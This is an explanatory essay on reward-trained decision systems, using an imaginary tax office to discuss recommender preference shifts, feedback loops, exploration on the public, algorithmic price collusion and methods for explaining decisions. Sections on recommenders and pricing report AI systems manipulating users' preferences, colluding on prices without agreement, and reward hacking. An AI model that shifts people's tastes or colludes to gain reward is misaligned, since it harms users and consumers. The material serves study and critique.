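A reward-trained system can also get more reward by changing the people it deals with. The clearest case is a recommender system, which chooses the videos or posts that a user sees. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) describes the user and her history with the service as the state, the item the system shows her as the action, and her response as the reward. Each item can change the state, because what she watches today may affect what she wants tomorrow.

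Suppose a woman watches gardening videos for five minutes each and angry political clips for two. After three political clips she gets hooked and watches later ones for nine minutes each. Ten gardening videos give 50 minutes of viewing, and ten political clips give 3 × 2 + 7 × 9 = 69. A system that considers only the next video shows her gardening. One that plans over all ten shows her politics, for the same reason that the tax office issued a warrant at a loss. The designer never asked the system to change her tastes, but the reward doesn't penalise it for doing so.

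Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using a simulation in which users' preferences changed in response to what they saw. A recommender that learned to maximise long-term engagement pushed all users' preferences towards the same point. A recommender with a short planning horizon did the same to a lesser degree.

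To judge whether a shift is suspicious, Carroll and colleagues compare it with a "safe" one, such as the way a user's tastes would have drifted if the service had shown her items at random. Their measure is

D = Σ E[ x·u − x·u_safe ]

Here x is the item the user chose, u is her preferences under the recommender, and u_safe is the preferences she would have had in the safe comparison. Multiplying an item by a set of preferences (x·u) gives her engagement with it, and Σ sums over time. In the example, the woman now watches an angry clip for nine minutes but would have watched it for two in the safe comparison, so it adds seven to the total. By this measure, the long-term recommender did 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40 per cent worse than one trained with a penalty for such preference shifts. The penalised recommender still kept its simulated users engaged.

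It is much less clear how far this happens to real users. Whittlestone and colleagues report the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 claim that algorithms designed to win clicks have made people's preferences more predictable and more extreme, and have contributed to the resurgence of fascism. Russell is also one of Carroll's co-authors, and they acknowledge in their later paper that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of preferences occurs in practice. Gilbert and colleagues add that the big social media sites relied largely on conventional prediction, although Google was moving towards reinforcement learning. Critics therefore can't blame reward training for everything people have seen on YouTube.

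*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects to the idea that a system should leave preferences alone, because people often consent to having their tastes changed. Someone might join a music service because she hopes to acquire a taste for jazz. The paper recommends learning users' meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences. This seems to describe correctly what users want, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their measure will penalise some harmless changes. But the operator would then have to infer meta-preferences too, and an operator that profits from engagement has a reason to infer that users consent to being changed.

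The same incentive can arise when the stakes are financial. Whittlestone and colleagues cite the example of a system that is rewarded for accurate predictions. It forecasts that a company will go bankrupt, stakeholders leave in response, and the company fails. The system is then rewarded for a forecast that it helped make true.

### Decisions that produce their own evidence

The IRS finds out how much someone underreported only if it audits them. Elzayn and colleagues call this the selective labels problem, and it affects any system that learns from its own decisions.

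Suppose a tax agency can do 1,000 audits across two towns, and 10 per cent of returns in each town contain errors. By habit it does 600 audits in the first town and 400 in the second, so it finds 60 errors in the first and 40 in the second. If next year's system divides the audits in proportion to recorded errors, it will again send 60 per cent to the first town, and the new records will seem to justify this. A system that sent every audit to the town with more recorded errors would get no new evidence about the other. In both cases, a resident of the first town who complained that the extra audits were unfair would hear that the data supported them.

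Dividing the errors by the number of audits would show 10 per cent in both towns and break this particular loop. It wouldn't help if the agency had done only a few audits in one town and, by chance, they made errors there look rarer than they are. A system that then stopped auditing the town would never correct the mistake, just as the tax office's system could get stuck with a value of −100 for warrants.

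People outside the system can adapt to it, which creates a slower feedback loop. Lambert and colleagues call this exogenous feedback and give the example of a news recommender that maximises clicks. Its designers treat the supply of articles as fixed, but editors respond by writing more sensational headlines, which changes the articles available to recommend. Taxpayers can adapt too, so the IRS keeps details of its audit selection secret to prevent people from manipulating their chance of an audit. This leaves someone who wants to dispute her selection with less information.

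Feedback also makes it hard to say who is responsible for a decision. Gilbert and colleagues imagine a person who starts watching violent extremist videos. The system learns to offer him more of them until he sees nothing else. He made the first choices, the system amplified them, and the designer chose a reward that the system could increase by doing so.

The evidence here is uneven. The labels are missing in the IRS's deployed system, but that system is not known to be reward-trained. Lambert and colleagues offer an argument for the loop through news editors, and Carroll and colleagues cite simulations in which even short-sighted recommenders influence users in undesirable ways. Such loops are also not unique to reinforcement learning. Gilbert and colleagues point out that an ordinary prediction model can create them if its developers retrain it on fresh data, and officials who search where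 they have searched before can create them without a computer. The main difference is that a reward-trained system is designed to learn from its own actions, so the loop can run without anyone deciding to retrain the system.

Random checks are an effective remedy. Elzayn and colleagues could compare different objectives only because the IRS had audited nearly 72,000 randomly selected taxpayers.

### Exploration as an experiment on people

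Those random audits fall on people the agency may have no reason to suspect, and they are unusually thorough: examiners go through the return almost line by line. In the IRS bandit study, more than half of the randomly selected audits found nothing worth changing. The people selected went through these audits so that the agency could learn about other taxpayers.

Exploration requires the same sacrifice, and a reward-trained system may explore continually. Whittlestone and colleagues point out that a system that learns by trial and error has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. They argue that this is unacceptable for a self-driving car that might run someone over or an energy system that might cut off a hospital. The tax office could face a milder version of this problem. To learn that a levy does no good when a debtor has just lost her job, the system may have to seize the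 bank accounts of several people in that position.

In a medical trial, researchers normally ask for consent, an ethics committee reviews the plan, and someone can stop the trial if patients come to harm. Gilbert and colleagues say that technology companies face no established ethical standards for the "human-subject experimentation implicit in any RL optimization". A debtor who gets a letter as part of such an experiment will probably never find out about it.

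Greece's Eva is an example of a deployed system that explored on the public, deliberately using some tests on groups about which it had little data. The burden on each traveller tested was a swab. Exploration also had a less visible effect on others, because a test used for it could not go to someone who seemed more likely to be infected. Beyond this example, the case that exploration harms people is an argument from how the method works. The size of the harm depends on the actions involved, and trying out warrants can do far more harm than trying out three wordings of a letter.

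Designers can let a system make some of its mistakes in a simulation, where they harm no one. Whittlestone and colleagues warn that policies learned this way often transfer poorly to the real world. They add that a company could train a system privately in simulation and release it only once it is fully trained, so the public would get fewer early warnings.

Refusing to explore can also hurt people. If the tax office always issued warrants, it would never find out that a polite reminder works just as well, and debtors would keep suffering needlessly. Officials have always tried things out, often without recording that they were doing so. An operator that logs the probability of each action can at least tell a person afterwards whether her treatment was a test. These are good reasons to explore carefully among mild actions, but they don't justify denying a say to the person who is harmed.

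### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Pricing provides a well-known demonstration of Gilbert and colleagues' category of multiple agents. Two hypothetical petrol stations each set a high or a low price every day. If both charge the high price, each earns 10. If one undercuts the other, it earns 16 that day. If both charge the low price, each earns 6.

A station that looks only at today will undercut. But suppose that its rival has learned to answer any cut with three days of low prices, after which both go back to the high price. With a discount factor of 0.9, the four days compare as follows:

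Stay high: 10 + 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 = 34.39

Undercut: 16 + 5.4 + 4.86 + 4.37 = 30.63

Keeping the price high is better, so a system that plans ahead doesn't cut it. But with a discount factor of 0.3, undercutting yields 18.50 compared with 14.17 for keeping the price high, and drivers get cheaper petrol. The stations can keep prices high without contacting each other or intending to collude. Each needs only a state that includes its rival's recent price and enough experience of what follows a cut.

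*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple reward-trained agents can learn to collude by themselves. In a simulated market, each agent saw the previous round's prices and received its own profit as the reward. The agents usually settled on prices above the competitive level and typically made 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and over several rounds both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels.

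The agents needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to set high prices, in a market much simpler and more stable than most real ones. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need centuries. Slow learning is now a weaker reason to doubt that this could happen in real markets. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on GPT-4 reached high prices within a few hundred rounds. GPT-4's developers had trained it partly with rewards, but not to set prices, so this is evidence of a different route to the same result.

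Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations and inferred from pricing patterns which ones had adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. That fits the idea that the programs had learned not to undercut each other, but the study could not observe how the software worked or whether it was reward-trained. The more recent *AI Finds A Way* describes a case of reward hacking and collusion between agents, though in a research experiment rather than a real market.

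Someone who overpays for petrol in such a market would find it very hard to complain about any single decision, because each station can truthfully say that it chose the price that earned it the most, given what the other was charging.

### The case for a written reward

Decisions that don't maximise a reward usually still have a goal. New York's old collection procedure treated a person with a first lapse like a chronic non-payer. Whoever designed it had in effect decided that the difference didn't matter, but the procedure didn't state that judgement anywhere. The IRS's main tool for selecting EITC audits, which dates from 2001, combines rules with risk scores. Public documents described its aim, but it took researchers with access to confidential records to show how much that aim affected who got audited.

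Reinforcement learning requires a designer to write at least part of the goal as a number. Despite their warnings, Gilbert and colleagues consider this an advantage because it makes commitments explicit, so institutions can examine them. A numerical reward also lets designers remove one component, retrain the system and see which decisions change.

The imaginary tax office illustrates what someone could learn. Its reward did not include the distress a levy causes. Suppose the designer now subtracts an amount for distress whenever the system seizes someone's wages. If that amount is 500, the levy is worth 800, and the warrant that leads to it is worth −100 + 0.9 × 800 = 620, still more than the letter's 390. The system switches to the letter only once the amount exceeds about 755. A debtor who thinks the office too harsh could then dispute the amount, but she could not do the same with an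 officer's instinct or a rule whose purpose nobody recorded.

This works only if she can see the reward, and an operator has no obvious reason to show it to her. The reward isn't the whole goal either, since the discount factor, the contents of the state and any limits on staff time also affect who gets a warrant. Whittlestone and colleagues expect rewards to favour the people who design or profit from them. Gilbert and colleagues make the deeper objection that people work out what counts as a good result partly by arguing, boycotting and passing laws. A designer who fixes the reward first may decide what counts as a good result before the people affected know it is being decided.

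## How can a single decision be explained?

A debtor who asks "why did this happen to me?" may be asking several things at once. In the imaginary tax office, the system issued a warrant because it valued the warrant at 1,070 and a letter at 390. That is an accurate answer, but she can do very little with it. She might want to know any of the following:

| Question | Answer in the tax office |
|---|---|
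| Which facts about me mattered? | The entries that make her file resemble those of debtors who had money to seize |
| What did the office expect to happen next? | A levy one step later, collecting 1,500 on average |
| Which part of the reward tipped the balance? | The money, which outweighed the extra costs |
| Was it chance? | No, unless the system was exploring |

*BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychology and philosophy to argue that when people ask why something happened, they are asking why it happened rather than something else, even if they leave the alternative unsaid. If a man asks why his barn burned down, a lit cigarette in the hay is a better answer than the oxygen in the barn. The oxygen answer is true but useless, because the barns that didn't burn contained oxygen too.

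The right answer for the debtor also depends on what she is comparing the warrant with. If she wonders why she got a warrant rather than a letter, the answer is the levy. If she wonders why she got a warrant and her neighbour didn't, the answer is probably a difference between their files. If she wonders why it came in September rather than March, someone may have added an entry to her file, or the office may have retrained the policy.

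### What the office expected to happen

A neural network that estimates action values outputs only the total, so an official who looked up the warrant would see 1,070 but not the levy.

Gajcin and Dusparic describe a way to recover the missing part. A program simulates the chosen course of action and the alternative from the same state for a set number of steps, then lists what happens in each but not the other. For the debtor, one list would contain a warrant and a levy, and the other a letter and a closed case. Their example is a grid world, a simple game in which a computer can replay every move exactly. A tax office would need a model of how debtors respond to warrants, and the resulting lists would describe a typical debtor, who may be very different from her.

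### When the reason is chance

A policy can also leave part of a decision to chance. If it sends about 12 per cent of a segment of New York's debtors to a district office at random, no fact about these people explains why one person was sent and not another.

Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10 per cent of requests. Nobody could object to the song on any one occasion, so they say that "there is nothing to explain" at the level of the single action, and that only the pattern needs explaining. They propose defining such a pattern as a number that anyone can calculate from the policy, such as the average probability of a warrant across a fixed set of files. They leave the method of explaining that number to others.

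This is fine for songs, but a person who faces enforcement is owed an answer if she asks whether the system chose at random, what her odds were and why the office used random choice. If she got one of the weaker letter wordings only because the system was exploring, an explanation that gave facts from her file as the reasons would be false.

### Splitting the reward into parts

Reward decomposition shows which part of the reward tipped the balance. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, start from the observation that a reward is often a sum of things that people would recognise, which the system receives as a single number. They keep the parts separate. The system learns one action value for each type of reward, and these add up to the ordinary action value:

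Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here c stands for a type of reward, and Σ means adding up over all the types. The imaginary tax office has two, money and costs:

| | Money | Costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant | 0.9 × 1,500 = 1,350 | −100 − 0.9 × 200 = −280 | 1,070 |
| Letter | 400 | −10 | 390 |
| Difference | +950 | −270 | +680 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the bottom row a reward difference explanation. A positive number is a reason for the warrant and a negative number a reason against it. The debtor can now see that the office expected to collect 950 more through the warrant and accepted 270 in extra costs to do so.

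With two types of reward, anyone can read the whole row. Some systems have more than ten, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of reasons that is enough to justify the choice. It takes two steps:

1. Add up all the reasons against the chosen action. Then take the reasons in its favour, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds that total.
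2. Remove the smallest reason from the resulting set. Then find the fewest reasons against the action that outweigh what is left. These show why the whole set was necessary.

The reasons against the warrant total 270, and money alone outweighs them. Erwig, Fern and colleagues tried the idea in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, using a game with nine types of reward in which a player collects fruit and avoids lightning. In one position, moving right had four disadvantages compared with moving up, worth 0.20 in total. Three of its advantages totaled 0.22, so an explanation could leave out its other advantages. In the vast majority of comparisons, a single type of reward was enough to outweigh the disadvantages.

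### A penalty for hardship

A penalty for the hardship a levy causes, like the one the designer tried earlier, gets its own column. Suppose the designer sets this penalty at 800. The levy comes one step after the warrant, so the penalty counts for 0.9 × 800 = 720 when the system chooses.

| | Money | Costs | Hardship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 400 | −10 | 0 | 390 |
| Warrant | 1,350 | −280 | −720 | 350 |
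| Difference | −950 | +270 | +720 | +40 |

The system now sends the letter. The minimal sufficient explanation contains both hardship and costs, because the 720 for hardship alone doesn't outweigh the 950 in lost money. If the office told her that it had held back to spare her hardship, it would be leaving out the costs, and she would have got the warrant if the system hadn't counted them.

By the earlier calculation, she gets a warrant if the penalty is set at 755 and a letter if it is set at 756. Her debt, income and payment record are the same either way, so the decision depended on the designer's weighting and not on a fact about her. She could have a reasonable complaint even if every entry in her file is accurate.

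### Getting the parts right

The split is useful only if the parts describe what the system will do. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that an earlier method for learning the parts doesn't do this, because it learns each part as if the system would pursue only that part.

The tax office shows how badly this can go. Suppose that after issuing a warrant, the office can either levy or do nothing. The value for money is 1,350, based on a levy, since that brings in the most. The values for costs and hardship are −100 and zero, both based on doing nothing. The total of 1,250 therefore combines the proceeds of a levy with the costs and hardship of not levying. The system would issue the warrant and then levy, even though the office would have told the debtor that it expected no hardship.

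Juozapaitis and colleagues found an error of this kind in a small treasure-hunting game. An agent standing directly below the treasure kept walking into a wall, because its value for gold was calculated as if the agent could still fetch gold afterwards. Their method first finds the best next action overall, then updates every part on the assumption that the system will take that action. They prove that the parts converge to the correct values if the system stores them in a table. For neural networks they ran experiments instead, and in the treasure game the learned parts came very close to the true values.

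Reward decomposition can also show that a decision depends on something the designer regarded as a technicality. Designers often add shaping rewards, extra rewards that guide a system while it learns. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained a system to land a simulated spacecraft, with a large penalty for crashing. Near the landing pad, where the risk of a crash should have mattered most, its choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards for speed and for distance from the pad. A tax office that added a small reward for each answered phone call, just to speed up training, might find in the same way that this reward determined whom it called.

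In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) write that explanations for systems with several objectives are scarce and consist mainly of reward decomposition and help in choosing between policies. Their alternative sorts a system's behaviour into groups of similar sequences, retrains a copy of the system with each group left out in turn, and measures how much each objective gains or loses. They tested it on simulated robots that trade one objective against another, such as speed against energy. The method can show which behaviours serve which objective, but it doesn't explain why a particular debtor got a warrant.

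### What the debtor cannot learn from the parts

A decomposition takes as given the forecast that the warrant will bring in 1,350, so it does not explain why the forecast is so high for her. If her bank account is empty, the forecast is wrong, but the office will still present it as the main reason.

She also can't learn about anything the designer left out. Before the designer added the penalty, the table had no column for hardship, and she couldn't have told whether the omission was deliberate. For New York's system, a decomposition would have had only one column, for money, and wouldn't have mentioned the limits on staff time.

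### Counterfactuals for decisions in sequence

Most counterfactual explanations concern the person's own file, unlike the threshold of 756, which concerns the designer's choice. To explain a prediction such as a credit score, a program looks for the smallest change to the file that would change the result. Researchers have applied the same method to reward-trained systems by looking for a state close to the real one in which the policy takes a different action.

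Gajcin and Dusparic argue that this copies the wrong idea of closeness. Suppose that the program finds three files similar to the debtor's, each of which would have got a letter:

- The debt is 30 days old instead of 400.
- The debtor has made 24 monthly payments on time.
- The debtor owes a third less.

Each file differs from hers in one entry, so a program that counts changed entries treats them as equally close. But she can't make her debt newer, and 24 monthly payments will take two years. If she has some savings, she could pay off a third of the debt by Friday. In a system that acts repeatedly, the distance between two states should therefore also depend on whether it is possible to get from one to the other, and in how many steps.

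They also point out that things other than the state might have been different. The examples below apply their list to the tax office.

| What varies | Example of a counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Features of the state | If you had owed a third less, you would have got a letter |
| The goal | If the office had been trying to set up a payment plan, it would have phoned |
| The preference between objectives | If the office had set the hardship penalty at 800, you would have got a letter |
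| An outside event | If your bank had not reported a new account that week, you would have got a letter |
| Expectations, such as laws and social norms | If the law had banned levies on wages, you would have got a letter |

The person may not be asking about a single action either. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a passenger in a self-driving car, who won't ask why it turned the wheel by two degrees but may well ask why it took that route. They suggest that counterfactuals should cover plans and entire policies as well as actions. A debtor whose wages the office has seized probably cares less about the warrant than about all the steps that led from it to the levy.

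Most of this is still a proposal. The methods that Gajcin and Dusparic reviewed in 2023 varied only the features of the state and explained only single actions. The newer methods described below take time into account but still search for a different state that leads to a different action.

### Searching the past and the future

Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, sets five requirements for a counterfactual state. The policy must act differently in it, and the state must be reachable, recent, plausible and reasonably certain to come about. Her method, RACCER, scores each candidate state by the number of actions needed to reach it, how likely the policy is to follow that path, and how much the result depends on chance.

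Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, have released three versions of RACCER and an older method, GANterfactual-RL, in a software library called EARL. One version of RACCER searches a tree of possible action sequences. RACCER-Advance searches for future actions that would lead to a different decision. RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and searches for past actions that would have led to a different decision. GANterfactual-RL does not use action sequences. It generates an altered state with a neural network trained on stored records.

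The methods for finding counterfactuals were compared on a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations. The state has 38 features, and at each step the system decides how many bikes to move and between which stations. The reward is −100 for each missing bike and −0.01 for each bike moved. The methods were tested on 100 states selected because the choice of action mattered a lot, and each method found a counterfactual for 99 per cent of them.

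| Method | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | under 0.001 seconds | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER, tree search | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

GANterfactual-RL is fast after about 16 hours of training, but nearly a fifth of its results broke basic rules, such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. The RACCER methods avoid this because they use only states that the simulation can produce. None of these times would matter much to a tax office, which could easily spend three minutes on a debtor's question.

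A bigger problem is that even the best method changed 31 per cent of the features, or about 12 out of 38. If the office told a debtor that she would have got a letter if 12 entries in her file had been different, she would learn almost nothing about which ones mattered. The test was also easier than her question, because Gajcin and colleagues accepted any change of action, such as moving nine bikes instead of ten. The debtor wants to know specifically what would have got her a letter.

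The RACCER methods also need a simulation that they can reset to any point and rerun. This is easy with bikes, but to use RACCER-Rewind on a debtor, an office would have to simulate how she would have reacted to a phone call in March. Gajcin reports that the methods struggle when there are very many possible actions. New York's system had only 11, so the lack of a reliable simulation would probably be the greater obstacle there.

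Her thesis also covers semifactuals, which are "even if" explanations. The office might tell a debtor that it would have issued the warrant even if she had owed half as much. If she was about to spend a month disputing the amount, this would save her the trouble. An operator could just as easily use a semifactual to discourage someone from correcting a mistake.

### What the debtor cannot learn from a counterfactual

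RACCER searches through the system's own actions, which in a tax office are letters, calls and warrants. RACCER-Rewind might therefore report that a taxpayer would have avoided a warrant if the office had phoned her in March. This could be very useful to her if she thinks the office handled her case badly, but it isn't advice about what she can do unless the simulation also includes her possible responses.

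Many counterfactuals are usually true at once, and whoever runs the search decides which one the affected person sees. An office could tell a debtor that paying a third of the debt would have changed the result, without mentioning that a slightly higher hardship penalty would also have changed it. A counterfactual also doesn't show whether the entries in the debtor's file are correct, and whether it can support a legal challenge is a separate question.

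### Dividing the decision among the facts

Feature attribution shows which facts mattered to a decision by giving each one a share of the responsibility. One principled way to calculate the shares is to use Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides the result of a joint effort among the players by what each one adds. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates this with a parliament in which three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two of them can pass a law, so each has a Shapley value of one third, despite the difference in size.

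To explain a decision, the facts in the file become the players. The share of fact i is

φ_i = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

Here v(C) is the probability of the action when the system is given only the facts in the set C, |C| is the number of facts in C, and n is the total number of facts. The sum runs over every set that leaves out fact i. The first bracket is a weight that makes the result equal the average effect of adding fact i, over all the orders in which the system could receive the facts.

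Suppose the tax office's policy uses probabilities and only two facts matter: the debtor has a known bank account, and she has ignored two letters.

| Facts known | Probability of a warrant |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 |
| Bank account only | 0.60 |
| Ignored letters only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The bank account adds 0.30 if the system learns it first and 0.50 if it learns it second, so its share is the average, 0.40. The ignored letters add 0.10 or 0.30, so their share is 0.20. The two shares add up to the whole rise from 0.30 to 0.90. Shapley values always add up like this. They also give zero to a fact that never changes anything and equal shares to facts with equal effects, and when two calculations are added together, each fact's shares add too. Beechey and colleagues note that no other way of dividing the credit has all of these properties.

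New York's system used about 200 features, which can be combined into roughly 10^60 different sets. No computer could check them all, so an operator would have to use an approximation.

A less obvious difficulty is deciding what the system does when it doesn't know a fact. One common approach averages over the fact's values among people who resemble the debtor in the known facts, and another averages over everyone. If most debtors who ignore letters also have bank accounts, the two approaches can give her different shares for the same decision, and nothing in her file determines which is right.

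### Explaining the wrong thing

Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier researchers often applied Shapley values to reward-trained systems without deciding what they were explaining. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things to explain: the system's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and the system's predictions of those outcomes. For the tax office, these are the choice of a warrant, the money the office actually collects, and the forecast of 1,070. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same three categories.

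A factor can raise the forecast value of an action without affecting the system's choice. Suppose that the size of the debt adds 300 to the value of the warrant and 300 to the value of the letter. Because it accounts for a large part of the 1,070, an official might tell the debtor that her large debt was a major reason for the warrant. But the warrant would have led by 680 anyway, so the size of the debt made no difference to the choice. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, concludes that Shapley values calculated from action values don't explain how a system behaves or how well it performs. Shapley values do explain a system's choices when they are calculated from the policy, as in the example with the bank account.

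Shares in the outcome instead measure how much better the office does because it knows a fact. A debtor might find this useful if the office holds something sensitive about her, such as a medical debt. If that entry adds almost nothing to what the office collects, she has a good argument for deleting it.

### Testing saliency maps

Systems that work with images often come with saliency maps, which are heat maps of the regions that most affect the output. One way to make such a map is to blur a small region and measure how much the system's output changes. People tend to read the bright regions as what the system was paying attention to.

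Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked whether this reading is justified. They first reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about reward-trained systems that relied on saliency maps. Only three came with any further evidence. They then tested several such claims by changing the game itself and seeing whether the map changed as the claim implied.

In *Breakout*, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Good systems often dig a tunnel through the wall, and the saliency map is bright around it, which suggests that the system has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the wall and its tunnel sideways. If the system had learned to aim at tunnels, the bright region should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as bright. Instead, it dimmed when they shifted the wall left and brightened when they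 shifted it right, so the brightness depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence.

The researchers also used *Amidar*, a game in which the player has to cover a board while avoiding enemies. The saliency map often highlighted the on-screen score. When they changed the displayed score, the system played worse, to a degree that depended on the change, but the maps stayed almost the same. They also found no meaningful link between an enemy's brightness on the map and its distance from the player, even when they moved the enemies themselves, although enemies had seemed to light up as they came closer. They recommend using saliency maps to explore possible explanations, which then need to be tested in other ways.

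The experiments covered two games and one type of system, so they don't show that every saliency map misleads. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a case in which researchers planted hints in the image of a game, and the map correctly showed that the system was relying on them. A tax file is also simpler than an image. Blurring a patch of pixels may not correspond to any real change in the game, whereas changing "two letters ignored" to "none ignored" has a clear meaning. But a program that changes one entry at a time can produce impossible files, such as one with a claim on wages but no employer.

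An operator would do better to follow the approach of Atrey and colleagues. If a debtor suspects that her postcode counted against her, the office can change only the postcode and run the policy again. This tests the claim about that decision directly, although other entries may still contain much of the same information as the postcode.

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) tries to build causes into the explanation from the start. It replays many episodes of a trained system and estimates how a change in one quantity affects another while the rest stay constant. It links two quantities in a graph only if the estimated effect is clearly different from zero. Players of a strategy game found the resulting graph of causes useful for examining the system's strategy. However, experts have to choose the quantities, and the method assumes that they have included everything relevant.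 This assumption is easier to meet in a game, where the computer has all the information, than in a tax office, which doesn't know who lost her job last week. If job losses cause both missed payments and ignored letters, the graph could wrongly show one of these causing the other.

### What the debtor cannot learn from the shares

If a debtor's bank account contributed 0.40 to the probability of a warrant, it doesn't follow that she should close the account. The calculation compares the probability when she is known to have an account with the probability when it isn't known whether she has one. It doesn't cover the case where she is known to have none. She needs a counterfactual to find out what would happen then.

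The shares also leave out the levy, which is why the bank account matters. If the account belongs to someone else with the same name, its share will still be 0.40.

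## How can a whole policy be made readable?

A debtor who knows why she got a warrant still doesn't know how the tax office treats everyone else. Some people need an account of what a policy does across all cases, such as an auditor checking whether it follows the law, a court facing claims from hundreds of debtors, or a union representing workers who all take instructions from one system. They can't get this account by reading the neural network, because its thousands of numbers mean nothing individually.

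### Copying the policy into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of tests that ends in an action. The tax office's tree might first test whether the debtor has a known bank account. If she doesn't, the office sends a letter. If she does, the tree tests whether she has ignored at least two letters. If she has, the office issues a warrant; otherwise, it sends a letter. This tree has five nodes, two for the tests and three for the actions, and anyone could apply it to a file by hand.

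Trees are hard to train directly from rewards, so researchers often train a neural network first and then fit a tree that imitates it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method for this called VIPER:

1. Run the original policy on many cases and collect the states that come up.
2. Label each state with the action that the original policy takes there.
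3. Give each state a weight that reflects how much a mistake there could cost.
4. Draw a sample in which heavier states turn up more often, and fit a tree to it.
5. Run the tree in place of the original policy, label the new states it reaches with the original policy's actions, add them to the collection and fit another tree.

After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. The fifth step matters because a tree that makes a mistake can end up in a situation the original policy would have avoided, and it must still act well there.

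The weight in the third step is the gap between the best and worst action values:

weight(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose that for one debtor the warrant is worth 1,070 and the letter 390, while for another the letter is worth 60 and the warrant 50. Their weights are 680 and 10, so the first debtor's state appears 68 times as often in the sample. If a small tree can't get both right, it will probably get the second one wrong and send her a warrant. The office loses only 10 in reward. She may lose far more, but the weights don't count her loss because they measure mistakes by the office's reward.

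Bastani and colleagues use an example to show why counting a copy's mistakes isn't enough. A corridor has a large prize behind a door near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The original policy walks left and goes through the door. A copy that always walks left differs from it only at the door, which it walks past, so it earns nothing. A copy that always walks right disagrees with the original almost everywhere but earns nearly as much. In the video game *Pong*, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to play perfectly, while a method that treated all mistakes alike needed 7,967.

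The tax office would have trouble with the fifth step. A half-finished tree can be run thousands of times in a game, but the office can't try one on real debtors. Without a good simulation of how debtors behave, it would have to stop after the first round.

Even a decision tree can be too large to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can always trace the rules that led a VIPER tree to an action, but people can't work through a deep tree themselves. A debtor might be satisfied with the 15 tests that applied to her, but an auditor needs the whole tree, which could have thousands of nodes. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) deals with this by cutting branches off a copied tree step by step, so a reader can follow how the large tree became a small one.

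### Checking every possible case

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can prove things about them. They copied a policy for a simplified *Pong* into a tree of 31 nodes, which played perfectly in tests. They then used a program to try to prove that the tree could never lose, but the program found that the paddle could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The researchers added one condition at the top of the tree, and the proof succeeded.

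A tax office could use the same approach to check that no path through its tree leads to a levy on someone who owes less than 500. This would be much stronger evidence for a court than a sample of cases, but the check would apply only to the tree. In the *Pong* experiment, the original network did not have the fault that the program found in the tree, and the researchers could not tell whether the network had others.

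### What fidelity measures

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the copy picks the same action as the original. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) defines it as

fidelity = (1/n) Σ 1[ T(s) = π(s) ]

Here T(s) is the tree's action in state s and π(s) is the original policy's. The bracket is 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over n states not used to fit the tree.

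Suppose the tax office sends letters to 95 of every 100 debtors and warrants to the other five. A "tree" with no tests, which predicts "send a letter" for everybody, has a fidelity of 95 per cent. But it is wrong about every debtor who got a warrant, and they are the people most likely to ask for an explanation. A similar imbalance occurs in experiments. *ReShap* (2026) leaves out one comparison in each of two video games because the trained policy took the same action throughout the recorded play.

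An auditor should ask for the tree's fidelity to the network on each action separately, and for each group of people she is concerned about. For an individual debtor, the office can run both the tree and the network on her file and tell her whether they agree.

A tree that gives one action per case also hides any random choices the system makes. In the segment of New York's debtors where about 12 per cent went to a district office, a tree could assign "no action" to everyone and still match the system's decisions about 88 per cent of the time.

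### The right action for the wrong reason

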